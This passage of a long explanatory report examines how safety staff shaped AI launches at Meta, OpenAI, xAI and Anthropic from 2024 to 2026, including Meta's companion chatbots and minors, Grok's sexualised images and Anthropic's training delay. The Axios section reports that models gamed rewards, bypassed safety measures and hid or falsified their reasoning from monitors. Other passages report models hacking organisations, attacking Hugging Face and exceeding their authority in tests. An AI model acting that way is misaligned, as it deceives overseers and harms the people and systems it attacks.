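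The clearest test of the promise came in November with GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational than its predecessor. By then staff ran both new tests before every launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the model did slightly worse on both than the October version, but better than the August one. Early results from real users showed a possible improvement on mental health and a possible decline on emotional reliance, but both were too uncertain to rely on. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating.

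A slight decline may be noise, and OpenAI had never promised that every score would rise, so this doesn't prove that it broke its promise. But the company had published no threshold for blocking a launch, so nobody outside could tell whether a result was bad enough to stop one. Willison also complained that the documents gave almost no detail about what the new tests measured.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. There is no direct evidence that this goal affected the decision on GPT-5.1, but it was similar to the measure that had outweighed the testers' doubts in April. OpenAI is first publicly known to have stopped a release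 over a model's behaviour in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority in tests rather than for flattery.

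## Companion and sexual chatbots at Meta, OpenAI and xAI

An *AI companion* is a chatbot with a name and a personality that a user can treat as a friend, a fictional character or a romantic partner. Between 2024 and 2026, staff at three companies warned their employers about companions or letting AI produce sexual material. Meta launched its companions in early 2024 and closed them to teenagers two years later. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, postponed it and later shelved it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released image tools that people used to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, and restricted the tools only after a scandal.

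### What Meta's staff wrote in 2024

The evidence about Meta is unusually good because it includes messages that employees wrote at the time. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. He won access to Meta's chatbot records at a hearing in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The company had objected that producing them four months before the trial was "entirely infeasible".

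Some of the employees' messages became public on 26 January 2026. The Reuters report that appeared as DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes or summarises these:

| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Offering adults romantic companions that play under-18s is not "advisable or defensible" |
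| In reply | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Staff should push to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors" |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name the filing conceals | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wants explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teens, and no adult romance with under-18 characters |
| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wants Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship" |
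| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and staff are working on romance chatbots that under-18s may use |
| Not given | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and Meta should ask whether it wants to be known for that |

Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with his safety staff that adults should not have romantic conversations with underage characters, but he disagreed with them about parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the AI off, and that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

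Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". The complaint is reasonable, since the state chose which messages to file and wanted to win its case. Zuckerberg also wrote none of the messages that Reuters saw. Employees were relaying his views, and a manager who wants to end an argument may say that the boss has already decided. But Stone relied on the same messages when he said they "clearly show" Zuckerberg ordering protections for minors, so Meta apparently accepts them as accurate on that point.

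If Zuckerberg did order those protections, they did not work. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users of any age, and that some played underage characters. In August Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot guidelines, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta said the passage was an error and that it was changing its policies. A simple drafting error is less likely because employees were already describing romance chatbots for under-18s as planned work in the March 2024 messages.

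The staff's objections probably reached Zuckerberg in some form, because his request for something "less restrictive than proposed" implies that there was a proposal. It's less clear whether all the objections came before the launch, since Meta released the chatbots in early 2024 and the messages date from January to March.

### How Meta came to shut teenagers out

Meta restricted the companions in several steps. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Meta announced parental controls for early 2026. Parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and learn what the chats were about. They would not be able to turn off Meta's general AI assistant, so the controls were less than some employees had asked for in March 2024.

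On Friday 23 January 2026, Meta said in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that it was "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it developed a new version. Adults kept their access. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that Meta had disclosed the pause quietly, days before the New Mexico trial. The employees' messages became public the following Monday.

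Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel gave a different reason, saying the company did not want to build parental controls twice, once for the existing characters and again for the new ones, according to LatestLY's *Meta To Temporarily Pause AI Character Access for Teens*. That explains why Meta didn't add controls to the old characters, but not why it cut off teenagers' access in the meantime, after almost two years without such controls. Perhaps Meta felt bound by its October promise and preferred a pause to missing its own deadline. But it made that promise after the Reuters report and the resulting anger in Congress, so outside pressure is part of this explanation too.

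In March 2026, the jury in a two-phase trial found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Jurors agreed that Meta had made misleading statements and taken advantage of children's inexperience, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The verdict was about Meta's social media platforms in general, so it provides little evidence about the decision to launch companions.

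New Mexico also had evidence from Meta's own tests. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified for the state, cited internal results in which the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure is the worst result, not the average, and it comes from one side's witness through his own university. Even so, it suggests that Meta had measured the problem itself.

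In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, and the company said it intended to appeal (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico for teen*).

*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, devotes three paragraphs to what Meta must do about chatbots. The company must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with them. It must also prevent adults there from simulating such interactions with a minor, a restriction Sinha and Davis had wanted 31 months earlier. Biedscheid thought misuse of the chatbots was to be expected, noting that Meta had spent much of the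 trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools and had then expressed "exasperated surprise" at the misuse.

Clegg's email would have supported Judge Biedscheid's point, since Clegg had predicted how teenagers might use the companions. But in finding that the chatbots were part of the harm, the judge cited Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, and none of the employees' messages. The messages embarrassed Meta, but it is hard to tell whether they affected the ruling. The order covers only New Mexico and lasts five years, a period that pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

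Publicity is the best-supported cause of the first restrictions, because when Reuters published Meta's guidelines, Meta said it would change them. The approaching trial better explains the timing of the worldwide pause. The 2024 objections may have helped indirectly by leaving a record for the state to find. Parents eventually got some of the oversight that employees had asked for. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta began letting parents see which topics their children discussed in its AI app, but not the conversations themselves.

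### OpenAI's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults starting that December. OpenAI's executives later spoke of a separate adult mode arriving in the first quarter of 2026. Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT’s ‘Erotic Mode’* describes December as the start of a policy change and the mode as a later step, so it is debatable whether OpenAI missed its first date or never meant to launch the whole feature by then.

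The best-known opponent inside OpenAI was Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, whose team wrote the rules for using the company's products. She told colleagues she opposed the plan. She was concerned about users' wellbeing and children's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026).

OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firing in February. According to Futurism, OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", while Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot, citing the Journal, reported that a male colleague had made the accusation.

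Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Her dismissal came about three months after Altman's announcement, which is consistent with either retaliation or a genuine complaint that happened to arrive then. The date of the complaint would help settle the question, as would evidence of how OpenAI had handled similar accusations against people who had not opposed a launch. Both sides have legal reasons to keep to their versions.

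Whatever the reason for the dismissal, Beiermeister's objection did not change the plan at the time. In February, Altman was still defending adult mode as a way to treat adults like adults.

OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode in early March. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to work on things that mattered more to more users, such as ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the statement, which doesn't mention safety or any objection from staff.

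Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely and gave a new reason, telling the Financial Times that it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment to chatbots. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account, which attributes the decision to opposition from staff and investors. Employees were worried about unhealthy attachments and about exposing minors to sexual content. OpenAI already had reason to take the worry about attachment seriously, because the heaviest users in its own 2025 study had fared worst. Investors thought the feature carried too much risk for a small commercial benefit.

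OpenAI also had technical problems. It had trained its models to avoid sexual conversations, and training them to take part proved difficult. The feature depended on *age prediction*, a system OpenAI had been introducing since January that estimated whether a user was under 18 and applied stricter rules if so. Some adults complained that ChatGPT had misclassified them as teenagers.

Those complaints concern the less dangerous mistake. An age predictor can treat an adult as a minor, which is annoying, or a minor as an adult, which would have given a child access to adult mode. Making the system stricter reduces the second error and increases the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 under 18:

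| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10%, or 10,000 | 2%, or 18,000 |
| Strict | 2%, or 2,000 | 15%, or 135,000 |

Under the strict setting, 2,000 children could still use the adult feature, and 135,000 adults would have to prove their age or do without it. Both groups would be far larger at a company with hundreds of millions of users. The lenient setting might be tolerable for a filter on violent stories, but it would be hard to defend for erotica.

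Proof of age can correct some of these mistakes. In the Meta case, Biedscheid found that a company can fairly easily establish whether someone is near 18, because people of that age tend to have a driving licence, a passport or a history of purchases. It is much harder with children near 13. If that also holds for ChatGPT, OpenAI could have solved the problem of age checks for adult mode with time, so the problem explains a delay better than it explains an indefinite hold.

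Business priorities explain the hold on adult mode better than employees' objections do. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI had closed Sora, its video app, less than a week earlier, as part of a turn towards products for companies and away from what OpenAI called "side quests". Sora was not a companion, so worries about emotional attachment probably did not prompt its closure. OpenAI was evidently willing to drop consumer products for commercial reasons, and might have dropped adult mode at about the same time even if no employee had objected.

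Some evidence still suggests that the employees' objections mattered. OpenAI said it would study attachment before deciding, which addresses the employees' worry more directly than the investors'. If it had only wanted to save money, it could have cited its priorities again, as it had a few weeks earlier. The staff may therefore have influenced the conditions for bringing the feature back more than the decision to shelve it. This is uncertain, because a company can also promise more research when it intends to cancel a product.

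As of September 2026, OpenAI had set no new launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The launch therefore counts as stopped, although OpenAI has not ruled out reviving it.

### Grok's image tools

While OpenAI hesitated, xAI was making Grok more permissive. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account. The reporters obtained internal documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, the social network Musk bought in 2022. Some sources were anonymous. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed questions.

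In spring 2025 xAI asked the employees who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing content. Musk, who had just left his US government post, began promoting a new measure, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Weeks later the company released Ani, a flirtatious companion. xAI instructed Ani to be possessive and extremely jealous, and instructed its other companions to use emotion to keep people talking.

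xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had at first told several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer that rule had changed, according to two people. One person who worked on the image generator said that users had been asking Grok to "undress" people in photographs since the spring, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

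Two people told the Post that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also said the teams had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI, which was a separate company until xAI bought X in 2025. For most of that year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while rivals' teams had dozens.

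X's usual defence against images of child abuse could not stop the new ones. It worked roughly like this:

1. Investigators identify an illegal image, and a shared database stores a record of it.
2. When someone uploads a picture, the network compares it with the records.
3. If the picture matches one, the network removes it.

An image that Grok has just made isn't in any database, so database matching can't detect it. To stop such an image, X would have needed to classify new images by their content or prevent Grok from making it.

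The problem was known outside xAI by June 2025, when a post on X complaining that Grok was altering photographs of real women drew more than 27 million views. In December xAI nevertheless built its editing tools into X, making them available to anyone with an account.

Three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and Grok's behaviour announced early that month that they were leaving. None is known to have left in protest, so their departures are weak evidence that they objected to the launch. But they left xAI with fewer experienced people to deal with what followed. Two other former employees, both unnamed, told The Verge that the company lacked safety standards. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, The Decoder reported.

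The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, but the estimate covered sexualised images of any kind. He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that xAI fixes the fault when someone gets around the refusals.

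X first warned users that it would remove unlawful material, suspend offenders and work with the police, according to CTO Magazine's *Grok AI scandal*. This put the responsibility on users. It then limited image generation to paying accounts, which critics said merely charged for the abuse. Later in January, X announced that it would block images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and xAI was to do the same in the Grok app. Post reporters found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app after the announcement.

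That wording is the best evidence that law and regulators shaped the restrictions. If xAI had come to agree with its safety teams, it would presumably have blocked the images everywhere, since they harm the person in the photograph in any country. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations, and some places banned Grok. Without that pressure, xAI had little business reason to restrict a feature that was attracting users. Daily downloads of the app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December.

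xAI also started recruiting for its safety team after the scandal. One of the jobs was to build software that detects abusive material, which the safety teams at X could have used a year earlier.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Decision | Staff objections | Technical problems | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta pauses teenagers' access, January 2026 | Partly overruled in 2024 | Chatbots broke Meta's own policies in tests | Press reports, Congress, a trial days away |
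| OpenAI shelves adult mode, March 2026 | Reported as one cause | Training was difficult, and age prediction made mistakes | Investors, lawsuits over ChatGPT |
| xAI restricts Grok's images, January 2026 | Ignored, according to former employees | Filters could not recognise new images | Investigations and bans |

Only OpenAI acted while its product was still unreleased, so it had no existing users to disappoint or revenue to lose. Employees who wanted to stop the launch were therefore asking for much less than their counterparts at Meta or xAI. OpenAI had also just seen the Grok scandal at xAI, which Thubron thought gave OpenAI's investors good reason to worry. X's failure to listen to its safety teams may therefore have strengthened the case made by OpenAI's safety teams.

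All three chief executives defended their products as a matter of freedom for adults but accepted that children needed protection. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teens, Altman promised erotica only to verified adults, and Musk said Grok would obey the law. Much of the disagreement with safety staff was therefore practical. Staff doubted that their companies could keep adult content away from children or prevent sexual content depicting children. Later events at Meta and xAI proved them largely right, but their doubts have not been tested at OpenAI.

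Meta took two years to act after its staff's warnings, while xAI changed its image tools within weeks of the scandal. The difference was probably due to public visibility rather than xAI caring more. Grok's pictures appeared on a public network, where journalists could see them and researchers could estimate their number. Conversations with Meta's companions were private, so outsiders learned what had worried the company's safety staff only through reporters posing as users, a leaked rulebook and a court order.

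## Delays and restrictions at Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

The employees who opposed sexual chatbots at Meta and OpenAI were arguing with executives who wanted to launch them. Anthropic's leaders say that they favor caution themselves. Chief executive Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, its safety staff rarely have to overcome resistance from executives.

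A reputation for restraint is also useful to Anthropic. In the same essay, Amodei says many people joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which one. His claims therefore need the same checks as OpenAI's account of GPT-2 or GPT-4.

### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was wary of demonstrating new abilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the systems already available to the public had narrowed.

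Anthropic worried more about a race between developers than about harm to Claude's users. OpenAI had the same worry about GPT-4 and called it acceleration risk. The timing of Claude's release fits this explanation, because by March 2023 ChatGPT had already set off the race and withholding Claude could no longer prevent it.

Anthropic may also have waited because it wasn't ready to sell anything. In the spring of 2022 the company was about a year old and had no commercial products. It would have needed staff to deal with customers and enough chips to serve them, which might have taken most of the year even if it had wanted to launch. Anthropic published its reasons in the month it launched Claude, so they are not evidence of what it intended in 2022. Internal plans from that summer would be better evidence. Anthropic was unready if it was already preparing a product and kept missing its dates,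 but its own explanation becomes much more likely if it started preparing one only after ChatGPT appeared.

Either way, safety staff probably didn't have to persuade Amodei, since he had signed OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it was withholding GPT-2. The decision meant that Anthropic did not start the race, but the effect on the public was limited because OpenAI started it a few months later.

### Claude Mythos: four months with a few partners

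In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. According to a post Amodei wrote on X that October, covered in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and until June let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them. It then made Mythos-class models generally available, with stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks.

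Giving defenders early access makes sense because a model that can help a criminal find a weakness in a program and break in can also help the program's owner repair the weakness first. Amodei said the four months had given many companies a head start on AI with strong hacking abilities, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

The head start was short. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had models of this class, and defenders had exclusive access for roughly half of that time. The restriction may not have held completely. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, states that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. If so, the restriction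 was less useful, but this is little evidence of why Anthropic imposed it.

Amodei estimated that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Only Anthropic knows when it could otherwise have launched, so outsiders can't check the size of the sacrifice. There are at least two other possible reasons for the restriction:

- *Publicity.* Few advertisements are as effective as the claim that a product is too powerful to sell, as critics had already complained about GPT-2. This could explain the announcement in April. It doesn't explain why Anthropic kept quiet in February and March, or why it waited until June to sell a model that had been famous for two months.
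- *Computing power.* A small group of partners needs far fewer chips than the general public. If Anthropic was short of chips that spring, it would have had to limit access anyway, and could have presented the shortage as prudence. Figures for its spare capacity between February and June would help to test this.

The new safeguards are the best evidence for Anthropic's explanation, because they address the danger it had described and arrived when access widened. But a shortage of chips could also explain the restriction, since the company could have built the safeguards while it waited for capacity. Safety was probably a real reason for the restriction, but it is much less certain that it was the reason for all four months.

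Amodei presented the restriction as a choice by the company's leadership, so his account provides no evidence that testers had to argue for it. The testers may still have mattered a great deal, since someone had to measure what the model could do before the leadership could be concerned about it. Safety staff can influence a launch by giving facts to executives who are willing to act on them, which leaves less evidence than a dispute does.

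Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had published a list of actions that he thought showed Anthropic was trying to win the race to superintelligence. According to 凤凰网, they included ordering $500 billion of computing power, giving Claude the lead in 26% of the company's internal research and development, and quietly changing its safety commitments. Calvin argued that Anthropic's employees would have called the same actions proof of greed if OpenAI had taken them. Amodei responded by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but had cost Anthropic money or slowed it down. Besides Mythos, they included strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

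Both lists could be accurate, because a company can hold one model back for four months and still race for the rest of the year. Amodei's nine examples show at most that Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage. Readers would also need a list of the times staff asked for restraint and he refused to know how often it does so, and he has no reason to publish one.

### The dropped pledge to pause

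Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the same month it first had Mythos-class models. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A written pledge gives safety staff something to appeal to. Under the old policy, a tester who found the safeguards inadequate could have argued that the company had already promised to stop. Under the new one, the tester may also have to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors to stop. Executives are better placed than testers to judge that, and they have a greater stake in the answer.

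There is a reasonable case for the change. AI develops so quickly that a rule written three years ago may make staff spend their time protecting against the wrong danger. A company that pauses alone may also just lose customers to a less careful one. But Amodei himself wrote in November that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new condition would almost never require Anthropic to pause.

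Anthropic withheld Mythos that spring even though it had dropped the pledge. The decision evidently depended more on what its leaders thought of the model than on a promise to pause. That is fine for safety staff as long as the leaders agree with them, but the pledge would have mattered most when a tester wanted to stop and the chief executive didn't.

Amodei made a looser promise in the November essay. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time and then actually stop. The promise also depends on what Amodei and his colleagues believe, whereas the old policy at least tied a pause to capabilities and safeguards that staff could test.

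It would help to know which of Anthropic's safety staff wanted the new policy, because its flexibility suits both testers stuck with an obsolete rule and executives who want to launch quickly.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delayed development, since the company had no product ready to launch. The launch may also be delayed, but Anthropic could make up some of the time in later stages.

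Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also improving the data and simulated tasks it uses to train its models. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

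Amodei denied that a safety or security incident, or a credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. That may be true of the immediate decision, but Anthropic had plenty of reasons to worry that year. In July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which staff discovered after reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had also paused some training that summer and autumn.

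#### Whether the delay was real

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches pointed out, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. But the blog also found the best evidence that the delay happened. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic described as a risk that it had recently delayed the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". This deserves more trust than an essay or a post on X because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before it received any public credit for it.

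According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft of the model's parameters. By late November, alignment was a main reason alongside security. Theft would be dangerous if criminals got a powerful model without its safeguards, but Anthropic would also lose one of its most valuable assets. A company that cared only about money might therefore have delayed training for security. It would have had less reason to delay it for alignment, unless it thought a badly behaved model would be hard to sell.

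Tech Trenches suspects publicity, because Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept appearing close to product launches or financing.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI development in a first essay |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its prospectus, which mentions the training delay |
| 9 November | Anthropic announces Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
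| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay in a second essay |

The blog acknowledges that it can't prove anyone planned this, and the pattern is weaker than it looks. Amodei's first essay appeared 10 days before a model release, and his second 11 days after the listing. But of the 91 days from September to November, 70 fall within 11 days of the filing, the listing or one of the two model announcements. These events were so frequent that an essay published on a random day in that period would have had a 77% chance of appearing that close to at least one of them.

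The rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't show that caution was profitable. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors did not panic about the delay. But the shares were also joining major stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Anthropic also made its decision before it could know how the market would react.

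An outsider with access to internal schedules could settle the matter. Evaluators from METR worked inside Anthropic and reviewed internal data from 12 August to 29 October, the period in which the prospectus was filed. Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work in the company with access like that of employees, and they could compare the November plan with the date pretraining actually starts. thezvi thinks the promise has already weakened in practice because AI companies want to protect their trade secrets.

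#### Who wanted it, and how much it slowed Anthropic

Amodei needed no persuading by November. In September he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months. The head of Anthropic's alignment work quoted the essay on X and agreed that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. If staff changed Amodei's mind, they probably did so during the summer. Messages from that period might show whether he resisted. In his essays he describes changing his view but doesn't mention losing an argument.

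Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but it is less substantial compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, which is more than Anthropic claimed, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, but even at 1.3 times, those 46 weeks would equal about 60 weeks at the old speed.

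Anthropic also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. This gives staff time to examine the model first. Safety and security research can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that the essay does not provide for anyone to check that the company waits the 14 days.

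Amodei wants the law to go further. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers, and wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of a dangerous model. If Congress agreed, Anthropic's safety staff would no longer depend on their leaders' goodwill. But a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Washington, leaked in October, was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei's November proposals are therefore either a change of position or a more ambitious version for the public, and the next bill that Anthropic supports should show which.

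#### The releases that Anthropic put off

The essay also disclosed launch delays. Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and had limited internal use of one model while tests continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the releases would wait until the company was better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays "costly", though Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in the meantime.

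These postponements are more relevant to launch decisions than the training delay, but they are harder to check because the models' names and original release dates are missing. In this respect they resemble the delays that Zico Kolter described in court, though Kolter was under oath. Anthropic's public releases in September and November don't contradict the claim, because the models it held back were more capable than the ones it released.

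### What staff told Axios about unreleased models

In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published six days before Amodei's essay, more than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

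The sources gave two technical reasons for concern. One was that more capable models become better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning without doing the task properly, and may bypass a safety measure if that raises their score. The other was that staff were losing a way to notice such behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another program can check it for signs of cheating. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

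The reason Anthropic gave for postponing its releases was the risk of misuse. A better system for detecting misuse can stop a criminal who asks Claude for help with a cyberattack, but it does much less about a model that breaks rules on its own and conceals it, which is what worried these employees most. Anthropic could therefore meet its stated condition for releasing the models without resolving their main concern.

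Employees with direct knowledge of the issue also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems inconsistent with Amodei's account of a cautious leadership. One possible explanation is that most of the complaints came from OpenAI, but Axios did not say how many sources came from each company. Another is that Amodei agrees with his staff about the danger but disagrees about the remedy. In his essay, he rejects the halt that some of the employees wanted as "infeasible and undesirable".

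An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model. In the remarks Axios quoted, neither spokesperson denied that employees had these doubts.

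The debate is probably real given the number of sources, though all of them were anonymous. It is harder to tell how common the doubts are, because the two companies employ thousands of people, some of the sources were outsiders, and the most worried people have the most reason to talk to a reporter. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had expressed a similar fear under his own name when he resigned in September.

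The Axios report can't have caused Anthropic's training delay, which appeared in the prospectus a month earlier. The doubts behind the report might have contributed, if staff had raised them with Amodei by October. His essay partly supports what staff said about releases, since it confirms that Anthropic had models it did not consider ready for the public. But there is no public evidence that he held those models back because employees objected, or that he would have released them if nobody had objected.

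A complete halt to releases would satisfy only some of these employees. Others want to stop training, which would have to be decided months before anyone proposes a launch. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so a model can do damage without being launched. Business Today reported that researchers also warned of risks from testing and using such systems inside a company. Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point.

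## OpenAI in 2026: warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman first reported this in The New York Times on 29 September 2026, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The employees wanted safer tests and had not objected to a launch. Executives reportedly answered that they had a release schedule to keep.

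### What the reporters saw and what they heard

The article, which DT Next republished, is based partly on messages the reporters saw and partly on accounts from employees who spoke anonymously and without permission.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Two employees warned that monitoring of the newest models during tests was inadequate | Emails the reporters saw |
| Employees asked about weaknesses in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety | Messages the reporters saw |
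| Executives replied that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time | The article gives no explicit source |
| OpenAI added no security measures in response | Unnamed workers |
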